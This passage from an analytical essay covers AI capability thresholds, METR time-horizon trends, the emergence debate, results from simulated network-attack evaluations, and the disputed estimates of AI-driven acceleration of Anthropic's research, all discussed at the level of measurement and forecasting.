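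A slower growth rate would matter far more than a shorter starting horizon. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with o1, which had a horizon of 39 minutes. Going from there to a month of work would take about eight doublings, or 4.8 years at their estimate of 218 days per doubling. Halving the starting horizon would add only 0.6 years, but if each doubling took twice as long, it would add another 4.8 years.

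Some evidence suggests that the growth rate on test tasks carries over to real work. AI performance improved by similar amounts on METR's messier and tidier tasks, and OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months. ErnestScribbler found that errors in the human completion times affect the length of the time horizon much more than its growth. But METR's messiest tasks were still tidier than much professional work, and OpenAI's results show fast growth only around the 50% level.

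The evidence therefore supports Naam's claims about current abilities better than those about growth. Agents complete far fewer real tasks than a test horizon suggests, particularly when a user needs them to succeed 80% of the time, although differences in timing may explain much of the gap. It is harder to tell whether they are also improving more slowly while the tasks keep changing. A company could find out by keeping a fixed sample of its past tasks, having newcomers attempt some of them, and testing each new model on the whole sample.

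## How steady progress can cross a threshold suddenly

A company that tests every new model on the same past jobs still has to decide when to say that agents can do one of them. People use "reached the capability" for at least four events:

- First success: an agent completes the task at least once, perhaps after many failures.
- Success in most runs: the agent completes the task more often than not.
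- Success without checking: failures are so rare that nobody needs to review each result.
- Formal finding: a developer declares that it has met a capability threshold in its safety policy.

These milestones can be years apart. Suppose a task has 100 steps that must all succeed, and an agent's error rate per step halves every four months. Once the agent succeeds in about 7% of runs, it is more likely than not to succeed at least once in ten runs. From that point, it takes about 8 months to succeed in most runs and about 32 months to succeed in 99% of them. The formal finding has no fixed place in this sequence, because it depends on what the policy requires and when the developer checks.

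Which event matters depends on the use. A criminal who can retry an attack unnoticed may need only the first event, because an agent with a 5% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 20 independent attempts. A firm that wants an agent to pay its suppliers unsupervised has to wait for the third event.

### How small gains produce a jump

With 100 steps that must all succeed, the compounding formula p^n gives:

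| Success per step | Errors per 1,000 steps | Success on the whole task |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100 | about 1 in 38,000 |
| 97% | 30 | 5% |
| 99% | 10 | 37% |
| 99.7% | 3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 90% |

The error rate falls by about two-thirds from each row to the next, so progress is steady in that sense. The largest gain in per-step success, from 90% to 97%, barely helps someone who needs the whole task done. The next two gains are only 2 and 0.7 percentage points, but they raise whole-task success by 32 and 37 points.

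Raising the success rate on the whole task from 10% to 90% requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 22, which takes 18 months if the error rate halves every four months. The jump will seem more sudden to someone who tests only a few of the new models, or who stopped paying attention while the success rate was near zero.

### The dispute over emergence

Emergence is the abrupt appearance of an ability as models improve. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it. They observed that on some tasks, such as three-digit arithmetic, models scored close to chance up to a certain scale and far above chance beyond it. They also argued that extrapolating from the smaller models could not have predicted these jumps. If both claims are true, further scaling could bring more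 abilities that nobody foresees.

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came from the way researchers scored the tests. Their argument has four premises:

1. A model's chance of getting each token (a word or part of a word) right improves smoothly with scale.
2. Many benchmarks use scoring rules that turn smooth improvement into a sharp rise. Under exact match, for example, an answer earns nothing unless every token is right.
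3. Test sets are often too small to catch the rare successes of small models, so their scores are recorded as zero.
4. The jumps disappear with a different scoring rule or a larger test.

The first premise is well supported for accuracy averaged over large amounts of text. Some individual skills may still improve suddenly, because a jump in one skill would hardly change the average.

The table above illustrates the second premise. Wei and colleagues had warned that exact-match scoring could make gradual gains look abrupt. But they thought this explanation was incomplete because they also saw jumps on classification tasks, where an answer is a single choice with no steps to compound.

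Schaeffer and colleagues had direct evidence for the last two premises. They rescored arithmetic answers from the GPT-3 family by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, and the improvement with model size became smooth. When they added test questions, small models that had seemed unable to do the arithmetic occasionally got it right. More than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities in BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests, appeared under just two scoring rules.

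A common reply is that all of this is true but the jumps still matter. A payment with one wrong digit in the account number goes to the wrong account. If people care about an all-or-nothing outcome, an all-or-nothing score measures it correctly. Schaeffer and colleagues claimed only that the published examples of emergent abilities were probably products of the analysis, not that models can't have such abilities. So the reply is mostly an objection to a conclusion that others drew from their paper, that sudden changes in what models can do are an illusion.

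The dispute also matters for forecasting because, if a smooth measure lies beneath every jump, researchers could extrapolate that measure and convert it into whole-task success. But the conversion magnifies errors. Someone who estimates success per step at 99% when it is 98.5% will predict that an agent completes 37% of 100-step tasks, when it will complete 22%. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) identifies another forecasting problem, which affects multiple-choice tests. A model's score depends on the probability it assigns to the specific wrong options as well as to the right one, and those probabilities are hard to predict.

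The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a panel of experts for governments, still includes the unpredictable emergence of new capabilities among the obstacles to managing AI risks. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* argues that the risk from misaligned models is low, but lists the possibility that capabilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of that argument.

#### Jumps during training

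Some jumps remain even with a graded score. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, studied induction, the ability to continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the same text. One measure of induction is how much better a model predicts a random sequence the second time it appears. In Pythia, a family of openly published models, this advantage was close to zero after about one billion tokens of training. In the next saved copy, after about two billion tokens, it was 9.7 on a natural-log scale, which makes the repeated tokens roughly 16,000 times more probable.

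An all-or-nothing scoring rule can't explain that rise. But Howe followed models through training, while Wei and Schaeffer compared finished models of different sizes. So the result shows that a skill can appear abruptly during training, but not that the published examples of emergence with scale were real jumps.

Howe also tried to forecast when induction would appear. Thirty small language models that differed only in their random starting points acquired it after 5,650 to 7,400 training steps. In every run, an internal component that looks back at the previous token formed first, a median of 975 steps before induction. Overall prediction error was just as good as this component's timing at ranking the runs by when induction appeared, but it typically gave only 50 steps of warning. Early, partial gains in copying did not help predict when the jump would come.

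The simple rule failed a test that Howe had designed to break it. In an artificial language where looking back at the previous token is useful for other reasons, the component formed in all ten runs that could never acquire induction, so every warning was false. Also requiring a small, simultaneous gain in copying eliminated the false alarms. The 975-step warning depended on the training settings too, and halving the learning rate more than doubled it. A proportional rule was more reliable. Across 80 runs, the warning sign typically appeared about 84% of the way to emergence.

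Howe limits these claims to small models and to named capabilities with known internal precursors. A multi-hour task draws on many skills at once, and researchers would first have to find out which internal changes precede success on it. They would also need access to the model during training. To measure false alarms, they would need training runs in which the capability can't emerge, and these would be very expensive with the largest models.

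### Smooth averages and abrupt tasks

The average success rate over many tasks can rise smoothly even if the rate on each task jumps suddenly, because the jumps happen at different times. For example, agents might go from almost never succeeding to almost always succeeding within six months on each of 100 tasks. If the midpoints of these changes are spread evenly over four years, the average rises by about two percentage points a month. Someone who needs one particular task may still see three years of failure and then a change to reliable success within six months.

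If the time horizon doubles every four months, an agent with a constant hazard takes about 18 months to go from 10% to 90% success on a single task. On METR's curve with a β of 0.8, which averages over tasks of the same length, the same rise takes about 32 months.

The average will rise smoothly only if the tasks depend on different skills. If one obstacle, such as an inability to click on moving objects, blocks many of the tasks, removing it could raise the average suddenly.

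A study of agents that work through a computer's command line shows that different measures of success can change separately. In *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training*, Dang, Just and Jia (2026) trained versions of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to imitate a stronger model's demonstrations. Each version saw only about the first 4,000, 8,000, 12,000 or 16,000 tokens of each demonstration. Each then attempted every task in the benchmark Terminal-Bench eight times.

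| Length of demonstrations (tokens) | 4,000 | 8,000 | 12,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks solved at least once in eight attempts | 24 | 25 | 29 | 26 |
| Tasks solved only once or twice | 15 | 11 | 12 | 9 |
| Tasks solved at least six times | 4 | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Tasks solved all eight times | 2 | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Total successful attempts | 78 | 97 | 111 | 110 |
| Training time in hours | 10 | 22 | 35 | 51 |

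The number of tasks the model could solve after the shortest training depends on how success is counted. In eight passes through the benchmark, it solved 24 tasks at least once, about 10 in an average pass (78/8), and 2 every time. A single attempt would usually have failed on 15 of the 24, so an evaluator who tried each task only once would probably have concluded that the model couldn't do those 15.

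Doubling the length of the demonstrations let the model solve only one more task at least once, but it doubled the number solved at least six times. When the demonstrations grew from 12,000 to 16,000 tokens, the total number of successes barely changed, but the model solved fewer tasks at least once, and fewer of its successes were one-offs. Differences of two or three tasks could be chance, so the drop from six to four tasks solved every time means little. The longest demonstrations also seemed to make the model persist too long, since its successful attempts took more steps on average.

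Dang and colleagues got a clearer improvement by choosing the training material more carefully. They trained the model first on the short openings, then only on the longer continuations that it already found most likely. At 16,000 tokens, this raised the number of tasks solved at least six times from 9 to 14, an increase of more than half, while total successes rose 15%, from 110 to 126. Neither increase could be inferred from the other, and progress would have looked much larger under a threshold based on repeated success than under one based on the average.

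### A 32-step attack on a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has a simulated company network on which an agent must complete 32 attack steps to gain full control. In early results from *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (Folkerts et al., 2026), the average number of steps completed with a budget of 10 million tokens rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in 2024, to 9.8 for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. No model had finished the attack, so a test that recorded only complete attacks would have shown no progress.

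With a larger budget, Opus 4.6 averaged 16 steps. In April, the institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and was the first model to finish the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 runs. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026) reported that a later version finished in 6 of 10.

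The average number of steps rose by a little over a third from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, while the completion rate went from zero to 30%. Mythos Preview's three complete runs account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven other runs averaged about 18 steps, only slightly more than Opus 4.6. Much of the difference between the models' averages therefore comes from the three complete runs.

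A few steps are probably much harder than the rest, so an agent's average can rise as it gets better at the early steps, without any complete attacks until a model gets past the hardest one. These results don't fit equal risk at every step very well. If every step carried the same risk and a run ended at the first failure, an agent that averaged 16 steps would finish about 22% of its runs, and would have only about a one-in-twelve chance of finishing none out of ten.

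On this task, the first success came about a month before success in most runs. The second date is uncertain, though, because ten runs are too few to show that the later version was better. If both versions had the same chance of finishing, the later one would still do at least this much better about 18% of the time by luck. Three successes in ten runs are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from 7% to 65%.

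Neither version was reliable enough to go unchecked, though an attacker may not need that much reliability. The simulated attack was also easier than many real ones, because the network had no active defenders and agents weren't penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts. On a defended network, a failed attempt could alert the target and prevent a retry, so a 30% success rate in the simulation doesn't translate directly into a 30% chance against a real company.

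### Two years of progress in one

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research concerns the pace of progress rather than a particular task. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), the company can meet it in two ways. One is a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is a doubling of the pace, so that AI capabilities advance as much in one year as they would have in two at the baseline rate. For the doubling to count, it must be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of it, and likely that the trend would lead to even greater acceleration.

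A threshold like this has no first success to observe. The pace could rise gradually from 1.9 to 2.1 times the baseline without any visible change in the company's work, yet the formal answer would go from no to yes. The pace is also hard to measure to that precision, as the estimates from 2026 show:

| Basis | Estimated pace relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public report, August | less than 2 |
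| METR's calculation from the private version of that report | 1.97 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 | 1.7 |
| Benchmark scores that include unreleased models, October | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's overall judgement, October | about 2 (range 1.3 to 3) |
| Toby Ord's reading of the benchmark scores | 1.4 |

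In August, Anthropic held that it had not reached the threshold, but Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this conclusion because its most concrete tests were becoming saturated. The private version was also less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes it as describing a factor above two as "plausible", although Anthropic thought its central estimate, just below two, was more likely too high than too low.

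METR, which had access to the private version, published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of mid-July were low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. It also found that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. According to Zinner, most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking the threshold had not been crossed by then. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is only 1.5%, far smaller than the uncertainty in any of the estimates.

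METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast in October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR wrote it after about 11 weeks of access to internal data and interviews.

#### What is disputed

Commentators disagree about how much of the rise in benchmark scores was a one-off jump. Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run, and that such runs usually bring a one-off jump. After allowing for this, Ord finds a pace of only 1.4 times the old rate. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez calls Ord's objection the strongest she has seen. thezvi agrees that the public models alone could be read as showing a single step at Mythos and no other change in the rate, but argues that the unreleased models rule this out. Three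 of them finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Three models over a few months are useful evidence against a one-off jump, but they are not much to estimate a lasting rate from.

According to Rodriguez, the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that benchmark scores were not METR's main reason for its conclusion, just the part that Anthropic hadn't redacted. Shlegeris may be right, but outsiders can't check how strong the other evidence is.

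The baseline is also uncertain. Infobae reports that METR warns growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, in which case a return to the normal rate would look like acceleration. Anthropic's speed-up also looks smaller when its models are compared with other companies' models than with its own earlier ones. METR suggests that Anthropic may have been catching up, or that its models were less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

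METR is confident that faster growth in computing power didn't cause the acceleration. It attributes about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, but is very uncertain about that figure. If progress is now twice as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times the historical rate. The current pace would then be double the historical rate, but only about 1.7 times what Anthropic would achieve today without AI. Zinner says the policy refers to both kinds of comparison, so the choice of baseline could decide a close case.

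Researchers' own productivity is a poor substitute for these measurements. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming the code was of similar quality, he calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though he notes that others at METR disagree. Even if he is right, the policy distinguishes doubled productivity from doubled progress. Research also needs computing power and time for experiments, which don't double just because people write code faster.

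METR (2026) had raised similar concerns about Anthropic's February report. It agreed that the risk from automated research was very low, but thought Anthropic's evidence was inadequate. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with few respondents and coarse questions, and had counted one missing answer as a no. METR also objected that Anthropic had not accounted for the possibility that research could speed up substantially before it was fully automated.

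#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's assessment. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, but that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions. Zinner says the redacted material includes forecasts of how future models will score, and thezvi says it includes the analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR also says much of the redacted evidence was open to several interpretations.

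In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. The safety concern is reasonable, and withholding the details also serves Anthropic's commercial interest. The public knows METR's estimate, but has to take much of its basis on trust.

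#### The formal finding

On 10 November, five days after METR's publications, Anthropic said in a filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. A day earlier, the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 had stated, with some uncertainty, that the model did not meet the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card assesses a single model and the filing assesses where the company's research is heading.

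The policy allows this because it covers a doubling that Anthropic expects as well as one it observes. A faster pace shows up in benchmark scores only after the research behind it has happened. In an earlier version of the filing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had previously identified a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

The formal finding came early compared with Mythos 5.2, but it may have come four months late given METR's view that the threshold may have been crossed by mid-July. Readers can't determine which description is better because, as Zinner notes, the filing doesn't give the size or date of the expected acceleration or name the models that would bring it. The company said it was still evaluating the finding's implications.

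### Deciding before the evidence is clear

Developers can also respond to uncertainty by acting as if a model has crossed a threshold whenever they can't show that it hasn't. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 without having determined that the model needed them, as it explained in *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). In February 2026, OpenAI likewise treated GPT-5.3-Codex as "High" in cybersecurity as a precaution, according to the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

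On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra had reached the next level, "Critical". It also paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet its strengthened controls, according to Reuters' *OpenAI flags possible critical cybersecurity risk in upcoming model Astra* (2026). OpenAI formally placed the model at the Critical level on 1 September, more than three weeks after this precaution took effect (*Path to Astra*, 2026).

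The reasoning is the same as for unchecked work, where a rare error can justify an expensive check. Suppose safeguards cost K and would prevent a loss of L if the model has crossed the threshold. They are worth having if the probability of a crossing is above K/L. If L is 20 times K, a developer should add safeguards once that probability exceeds 5%, long before it could prove that the model has crossed the threshold.

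Ruling out a capability takes many runs. If a model fails a simulated attack ten times in a row, its true success rate could still be as high as 26%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1% at the same confidence level, an evaluator would need 299 failures in a row. The evaluator would also have to be confident that the tests drew out the model's full ability, because a better prompt or a larger token budget might turn failures into successes. Opus 4.6's progress through the simulated network depended heavily on how many tokens it could use.

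A developer can't use a saturated test to show that a threshold is still out of reach, which was Anthropic's difficulty in August. When a developer applies a precautionary designation because it "cannot rule out" a dangerous capability, the model may be close to that capability, or the developer may lack a test hard enough to tell. Publishing the number of runs, the success rate and the conditions of each test would help outsiders distinguish the two.

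## Forecasting when a capability will arrive

If developers could predict when a model will cross a threshold, they could build safeguards before any test showed a crossing. The most common way to make such a prediction is to extend METR's trend line until it reaches the task length that the threshold seems to require. This argument has four premises:

1. The horizon of the best models has grown exponentially, meaning that it doubles in a roughly constant number of months.
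2. It will keep doubling at that rate.
3. The threshold corresponds to a known horizon at a known success rate.
4. Success on test tasks carries over to the use in question.

If all four are true, then

months to threshold = doubling time × log2(target horizon / current horizon)

The logarithm is the number of doublings still needed. Suppose the best agents have a 50% horizon of 40 hours, and the threshold requires 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work. The ratio is about 4.2, which is 2.1 doublings. Agents would reach the threshold in about 14 months if the horizon doubles every 7 months, or in about 7 months if it doubles every 3.6 months.

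### How fast the horizon has grown

The published doubling times differ by more than a factor of two, depending on the years and tasks they cover:

| Models included | Task suite | Doubling time | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 196 days | 162 to 223 days |
| 2023 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 165 days | 129 to 211 days |
| 2023 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 131 days | 107 to 161 days |
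| 2024 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.0 | 109 days | none given |
| 2024 to 2025 | Time Horizon 1.1 | 89 days | none given |
| Up to November 2026 | METR's longer suite | 3.6 months (about 110 days) | none given |

METR published every row except the last in January 2026. The long-run doubling time that people usually quote as "7 months" is the 196 days in the top row, or about six and a half months. Faisal took the last row second-hand from The Information's reporting on METR's November update. If that figure is right, there is no sign that growth sped up again in 2026, because it is longer than the 89 days for 2024 and 2025.

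Changing the tasks can shift the trend even when the models stay the same. On the original suite, an early version of GPT-4 had a horizon of 5.4 minutes and Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes. On the new suite, their horizons were 3.5 and 320 minutes. The two models came out about 32 months apart, so the doubling time between them was 172 days on the original suite and 151 days on the new one. METR thinks the new suite is better overall, but says it measures a slightly different trend.

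The flat stretch in difficulty that Fithian found between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks could also make ability seem to have grown faster than it did. The best models crossed this stretch between 2023 and early 2025, so steady gains in ability would have made time horizons grow quickly and then more slowly. But growth did not slow after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was already past the stretch with a horizon of about an hour. A little under a year later, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, an increase of 3.6 doublings, or roughly one every three months.

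That calculation depends heavily on the 12-hour estimate. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. At the lower end, the horizon would have doubled every 4.7 months, still faster than the long-run trend. Comparing Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.5, which came out two and a half months earlier and had a horizon of about five hours, is much less informative, because the interval for Opus 4.6 allows a doubling time anywhere from three weeks to more than two years.

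### Whether it will keep doubling at the same rate

Even a good fit to past results doesn't establish that growth is exponential. Moss, whose reanalysis of METR's results produced the disputed 80% horizons, also concluded that the data can't distinguish between growth trajectories.

Suppose the horizon doubles four times in 16 months, from 1 hour to 16 hours. The doublings may all take the same time, or each may take 10% more or 10% less time than the one before.

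| Time per doubling | Horizon after 8 months | Horizon after 16 months | Further months to 2,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grows by 10% each time | 4.5 hours | 16 hours | 48 |
| Stays the same | 4 hours | 16 hours | 28 |
| Shrinks by 10% each time | 3.5 hours | 16 hours | 16 |

After eight months, the curves are at most an hour apart. METR estimated GPT-5's horizon at about three and a half hours, with an interval from two to eight hours, so measurements this imprecise could not tell the curves apart. But the curves take anywhere from 16 months to four years to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of work. If each doubling kept taking 10% less time, the horizon would become infinite about 30 months after the 16-month mark, because the remaining doubling times have a finite sum. This follows from the formula alone and is not evidence that real horizons would do the same.

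Forecasters therefore have to ask what caused the recent growth and whether it will last. One possible cause is that developers have put a rising share of their computing power into reinforcement learning, which rewards models for succeeding at tasks. That share can't exceed 100%, so this source of extra growth would eventually run out. A slowdown in 2027 would still leave models about two years ahead of the old trend, because two years of doubling every 3.5 months instead of every 7 produces 3.4 extra doublings, which would have taken another two years at the old rate.

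The areas where progress sped up give this explanation some support. A study by Epoch AI found acceleration on three measures that focus mainly on programming and mathematics. Programs can check the answers in these fields, so the fields are well suited to reinforcement learning. Epoch AI didn't see the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test that gives models no access to external tools. But it had only about a year of WeirdML results from before reasoning models arrived, so it could easily have missed a change.

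Growth could instead accelerate if AI systems are speeding up AI research. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to this. According to Infobae, METR saw no evidence of major obstacles in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident in that conclusion, because its understanding of the possible obstacles changed several times during the assessment.

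The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, cited in Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, find instead that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR, however, is confident that faster growth in computing power wasn't the cause. Both findings could be right, since inputs include more than computing power, but they lead to different forecasts. If spending caused the acceleration, progress will slow when companies can no longer increase their budgets as quickly, whereas if AI systems caused it, better models could speed up research even on a constant budget.

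### Which horizon and success rate a threshold requires

The formula needs a target horizon, but most capability thresholds aren't stated as horizons. "Can do the work of a research engineer" could mean a horizon of a week, a month or a year.

An error in the target task length shifts the forecast date less than one might expect, because the date depends on the logarithm of the target. If the true target is ten times longer than the forecaster assumed, agents need another 3.3 doublings (log2 of 10) to reach it. That adds about 12 months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, and 23 months if it is 7 months.

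Errors in the human completion times shift the forecast in the same way. ErnestScribbler calculated that a consistent timing error could move all horizons by a factor of 2.3, which is 1.2 doublings, or 4 to 8 months. This error affects the forecast only if the threshold is stated in real hours of work. It would cancel out if the threshold were defined by tasks from METR's own suite, because the current and target horizons would both be wrong by the same factor.

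#### Projects that take months

Agents may not need a long horizon to complete very long projects. Cotra points out that people can't usefully divide a typical one-hour task, such as fixing one failing test, because each action depends on all the earlier ones. A month of work is much easier to divide, and companies nearly always break up projects that take years. She suspects that many large software projects are collections of tasks that each take a few weeks.

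If every large project could be split into smaller tasks, agents that could consistently do 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some agents acting as managers and assigning work to others. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding how the whole fits together. Dividing a six-month project cleanly enough for workers without that understanding might take two months.

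The table applies these possibilities to a six-month project, starting from a horizon of 40 hours:

| What the project requires | Target horizon | Months at 3.6 per doubling | Months at 7 per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the separate pieces | 80 hours | 4 | 7 |
| Someone to divide the work, taking two months | 333 hours | 11 | 21 |
| One agent doing all the work | 1,000 hours | 17 | 33 |

At the faster rate, two forecasters who agree on all of METR's data could still disagree by more than a year about when agents will complete such a project. One of Cotra's colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need, because this may better reflect how much of a task can't be split among people.

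#### Success rates

The target also depends on how often the agent has to succeed. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI progress, objects in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that METR's best-known chart requires only 50% success. He says there are no data at 95% or 99%, so nobody knows whether those curves will keep rising. He is right about high reliability, where estimates depend on the shape of the success curve, but METR's data do allow rough estimates up to about 80%.

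On METR's curve, the number of doublings needed to move from one success rate to another on tasks of a fixed length is

log2(later odds / earlier odds) / β

The odds of success are 1 to 4 at a 20% success rate and 4 to 1 at 80%, so they have to grow 16-fold, or double four times. With a β of 0.8, this takes five doublings of the horizon (4/0.8). Agents would therefore take 18 months to go from 20% to 80% on two-hour tasks if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months, and 35 months if it doubles every 7. Going from 50% to 80% would take half as long.

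Forecasters who agree on the success curve can still disagree about whether a capability has "arrived", because for a year and a half or more, agents complete enough of the tasks for impressive demonstrations but fail often enough to frustrate anyone who relies on them.

#### Smaller errors but less warning

Faster growth makes forecasts more accurate when measured in months, because a tenfold error in the target shifts the forecast date by 12 months instead of 23. But it also shortens the time between the first signs of a capability and its becoming dependable, from 35 months to 18. The error is about two-thirds of this warning time in both cases (3.3 doublings out of 5), so the forecast is no more useful for planning.

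Preparations don't speed up when capabilities grow faster. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build, and a developer starts work on it when agents complete 20% of the dangerous tasks. If agents' time horizon doubles every 7 months, the safeguard is ready 11 months before they reach 80%. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the safeguard is six months late. Measuring capabilities also takes a noticeable share of the available time. METR's assessment of Anthropic took 11 weeks, and a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months grows by about 60% in that time.

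### From test tasks to a particular use

A constant gap between AI performance on tests and on real work would only delay when AI reaches a capability threshold, so the larger risk for a forecast is that performance on the two grows at different rates. Developers have more trouble using reinforcement learning on work that has no clear standard of success or whose results take a long time to judge. Deciding what to research next is one example, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review's reporting. The acceleration that Epoch AI found may not extend to such work.

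A company can avoid this premise by extrapolating its own results, but it still has to choose which number to extrapolate. OpenAI estimated that agents completed 23% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks in March 2026 and 46% in October, so the odds of success rose from 0.30 to 0.85. If the odds keep growing at that rate, agents will complete 80% of these tasks about 10 months later, in late summer 2027.

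But the 80% horizon calculated from OpenAI's results grew only from about 13 minutes in March to 16 in October. At that rate, it would take more than five years to reach 2.8 hours, the midpoint of the same group. Both forecasts use the same data to predict the same event. The 10-month forecast is more credible because it uses success rates that OpenAI estimated for tasks of that length, but it still assumes that researchers will keep giving agents the same mix of tasks.

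### Forecasting benchmark scores

Estimating time horizons requires data on how long tasks take humans, which most benchmarks lack. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark et al., 2025) tested whether researchers could forecast benchmark scores from more widely available information.

The simplest approach fits an S-shaped curve to the best scores so far, plotted against either the models' release dates or the amount of computation used to train them. A two-step approach first predicts a general measure of ability, then uses it to predict the benchmark score. Pimpale and colleagues tried two such measures. One was a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where users choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The other, called PC-1, is the single number that best summarises a model's scores across many benchmarks.

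With release date x, ability z and score y, the two steps are

z = cx + d

y = σ(ez + f)

where σ is again the S-shaped function and the other letters are constants that the researchers estimate from data. Putting the first equation into the second gives y = σ(ecx + ed + f), which is an S-curve in the release date, just like the one-step method. The two-step method therefore doesn't assume a different shape of progress. Its advantage is that it can use more data. Only record-setting models show how quickly the frontier moves, but any model can help show which benchmark score goes with which level of ability.

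To compare the methods, Pimpale and colleagues sorted 38 models by release date into four groups. They fitted each method to the earliest group and predicted the next one, then repeated this with more groups. The table gives the typical error for record-setting models, in percentage points (root mean square error):

| General measure of ability | Starting from release date | Starting from training computation |
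|---|---|---|
| None (one step) | 12.5 | 11.9 |
| Elo rating | 9.5 | 19.7 |
| PC-1 | 8.2 | 10.5 |

Using an intermediate measure improved forecasts based on release dates, but using the Elo rating made forecasts based on computation much worse. The ranking of the methods is uncertain because each group had so few record-setting models. The benchmarks in this comparison also tested knowledge and reasoning rather than work over many steps.

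Pimpale and colleagues then used release dates and Elo ratings to forecast how agents would score at the beginning of 2026. They made one forecast for agents with a simple set-up and another for agents with the best available tools and prompts:

| Benchmark | Simple set-up | Best set-up |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (repairing software) | 54% | 87% |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 55% | 66% |

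The two forecasts for SWE-bench Verified differ by 33 percentage points, more than three times the method's typical error. Claude 3.5 Sonnet completed about 33% of the tasks with the researchers' own simple software and 62.2% with the best public software known to use the model. A forecast that doesn't specify the set-up could look accurate or badly wrong depending on who runs the test. Pimpale and colleagues also warned that their forecasts might be too low because they didn't account for models that use more computation while working on a task.

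Unlike horizons, benchmark scores have a ceiling. Once the best models score close to 100%, later models can't score much higher however capable they are, so the method is better at predicting when a benchmark will saturate than at predicting anything that happens afterwards.

### How forecasts have fared

In its first forecast, in March 2025, METR was fairly confident that the growth rate was between one and four doublings a year. Nearly all later estimates fall in that range, but it is too wide to be much use for setting a date, because five doublings could take anywhere from 15 months to five years. METR also said that if the six-year trend continued for another two to four years, general-purpose agents would be able to do a wide range of week-long tasks. GPT-6 Astra was reported to reach a working week before the earliest of those dates, although only on METR's kinds of task.

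Ajeya Cotra published a more precise forecast on 14 January 2026. Opus 4.5 had a horizon of about five hours, and extending the long-run trend from there gave a little less than 20 hours for the best model at the end of the year. Cotra raised her median to 24 hours in case growth had sped up, and put her 80th percentile at about 40 hours. The 89-day doubling time that METR published the same month would have given more than 100 hours. Nearly all of the difference came from which years were included in the trend.

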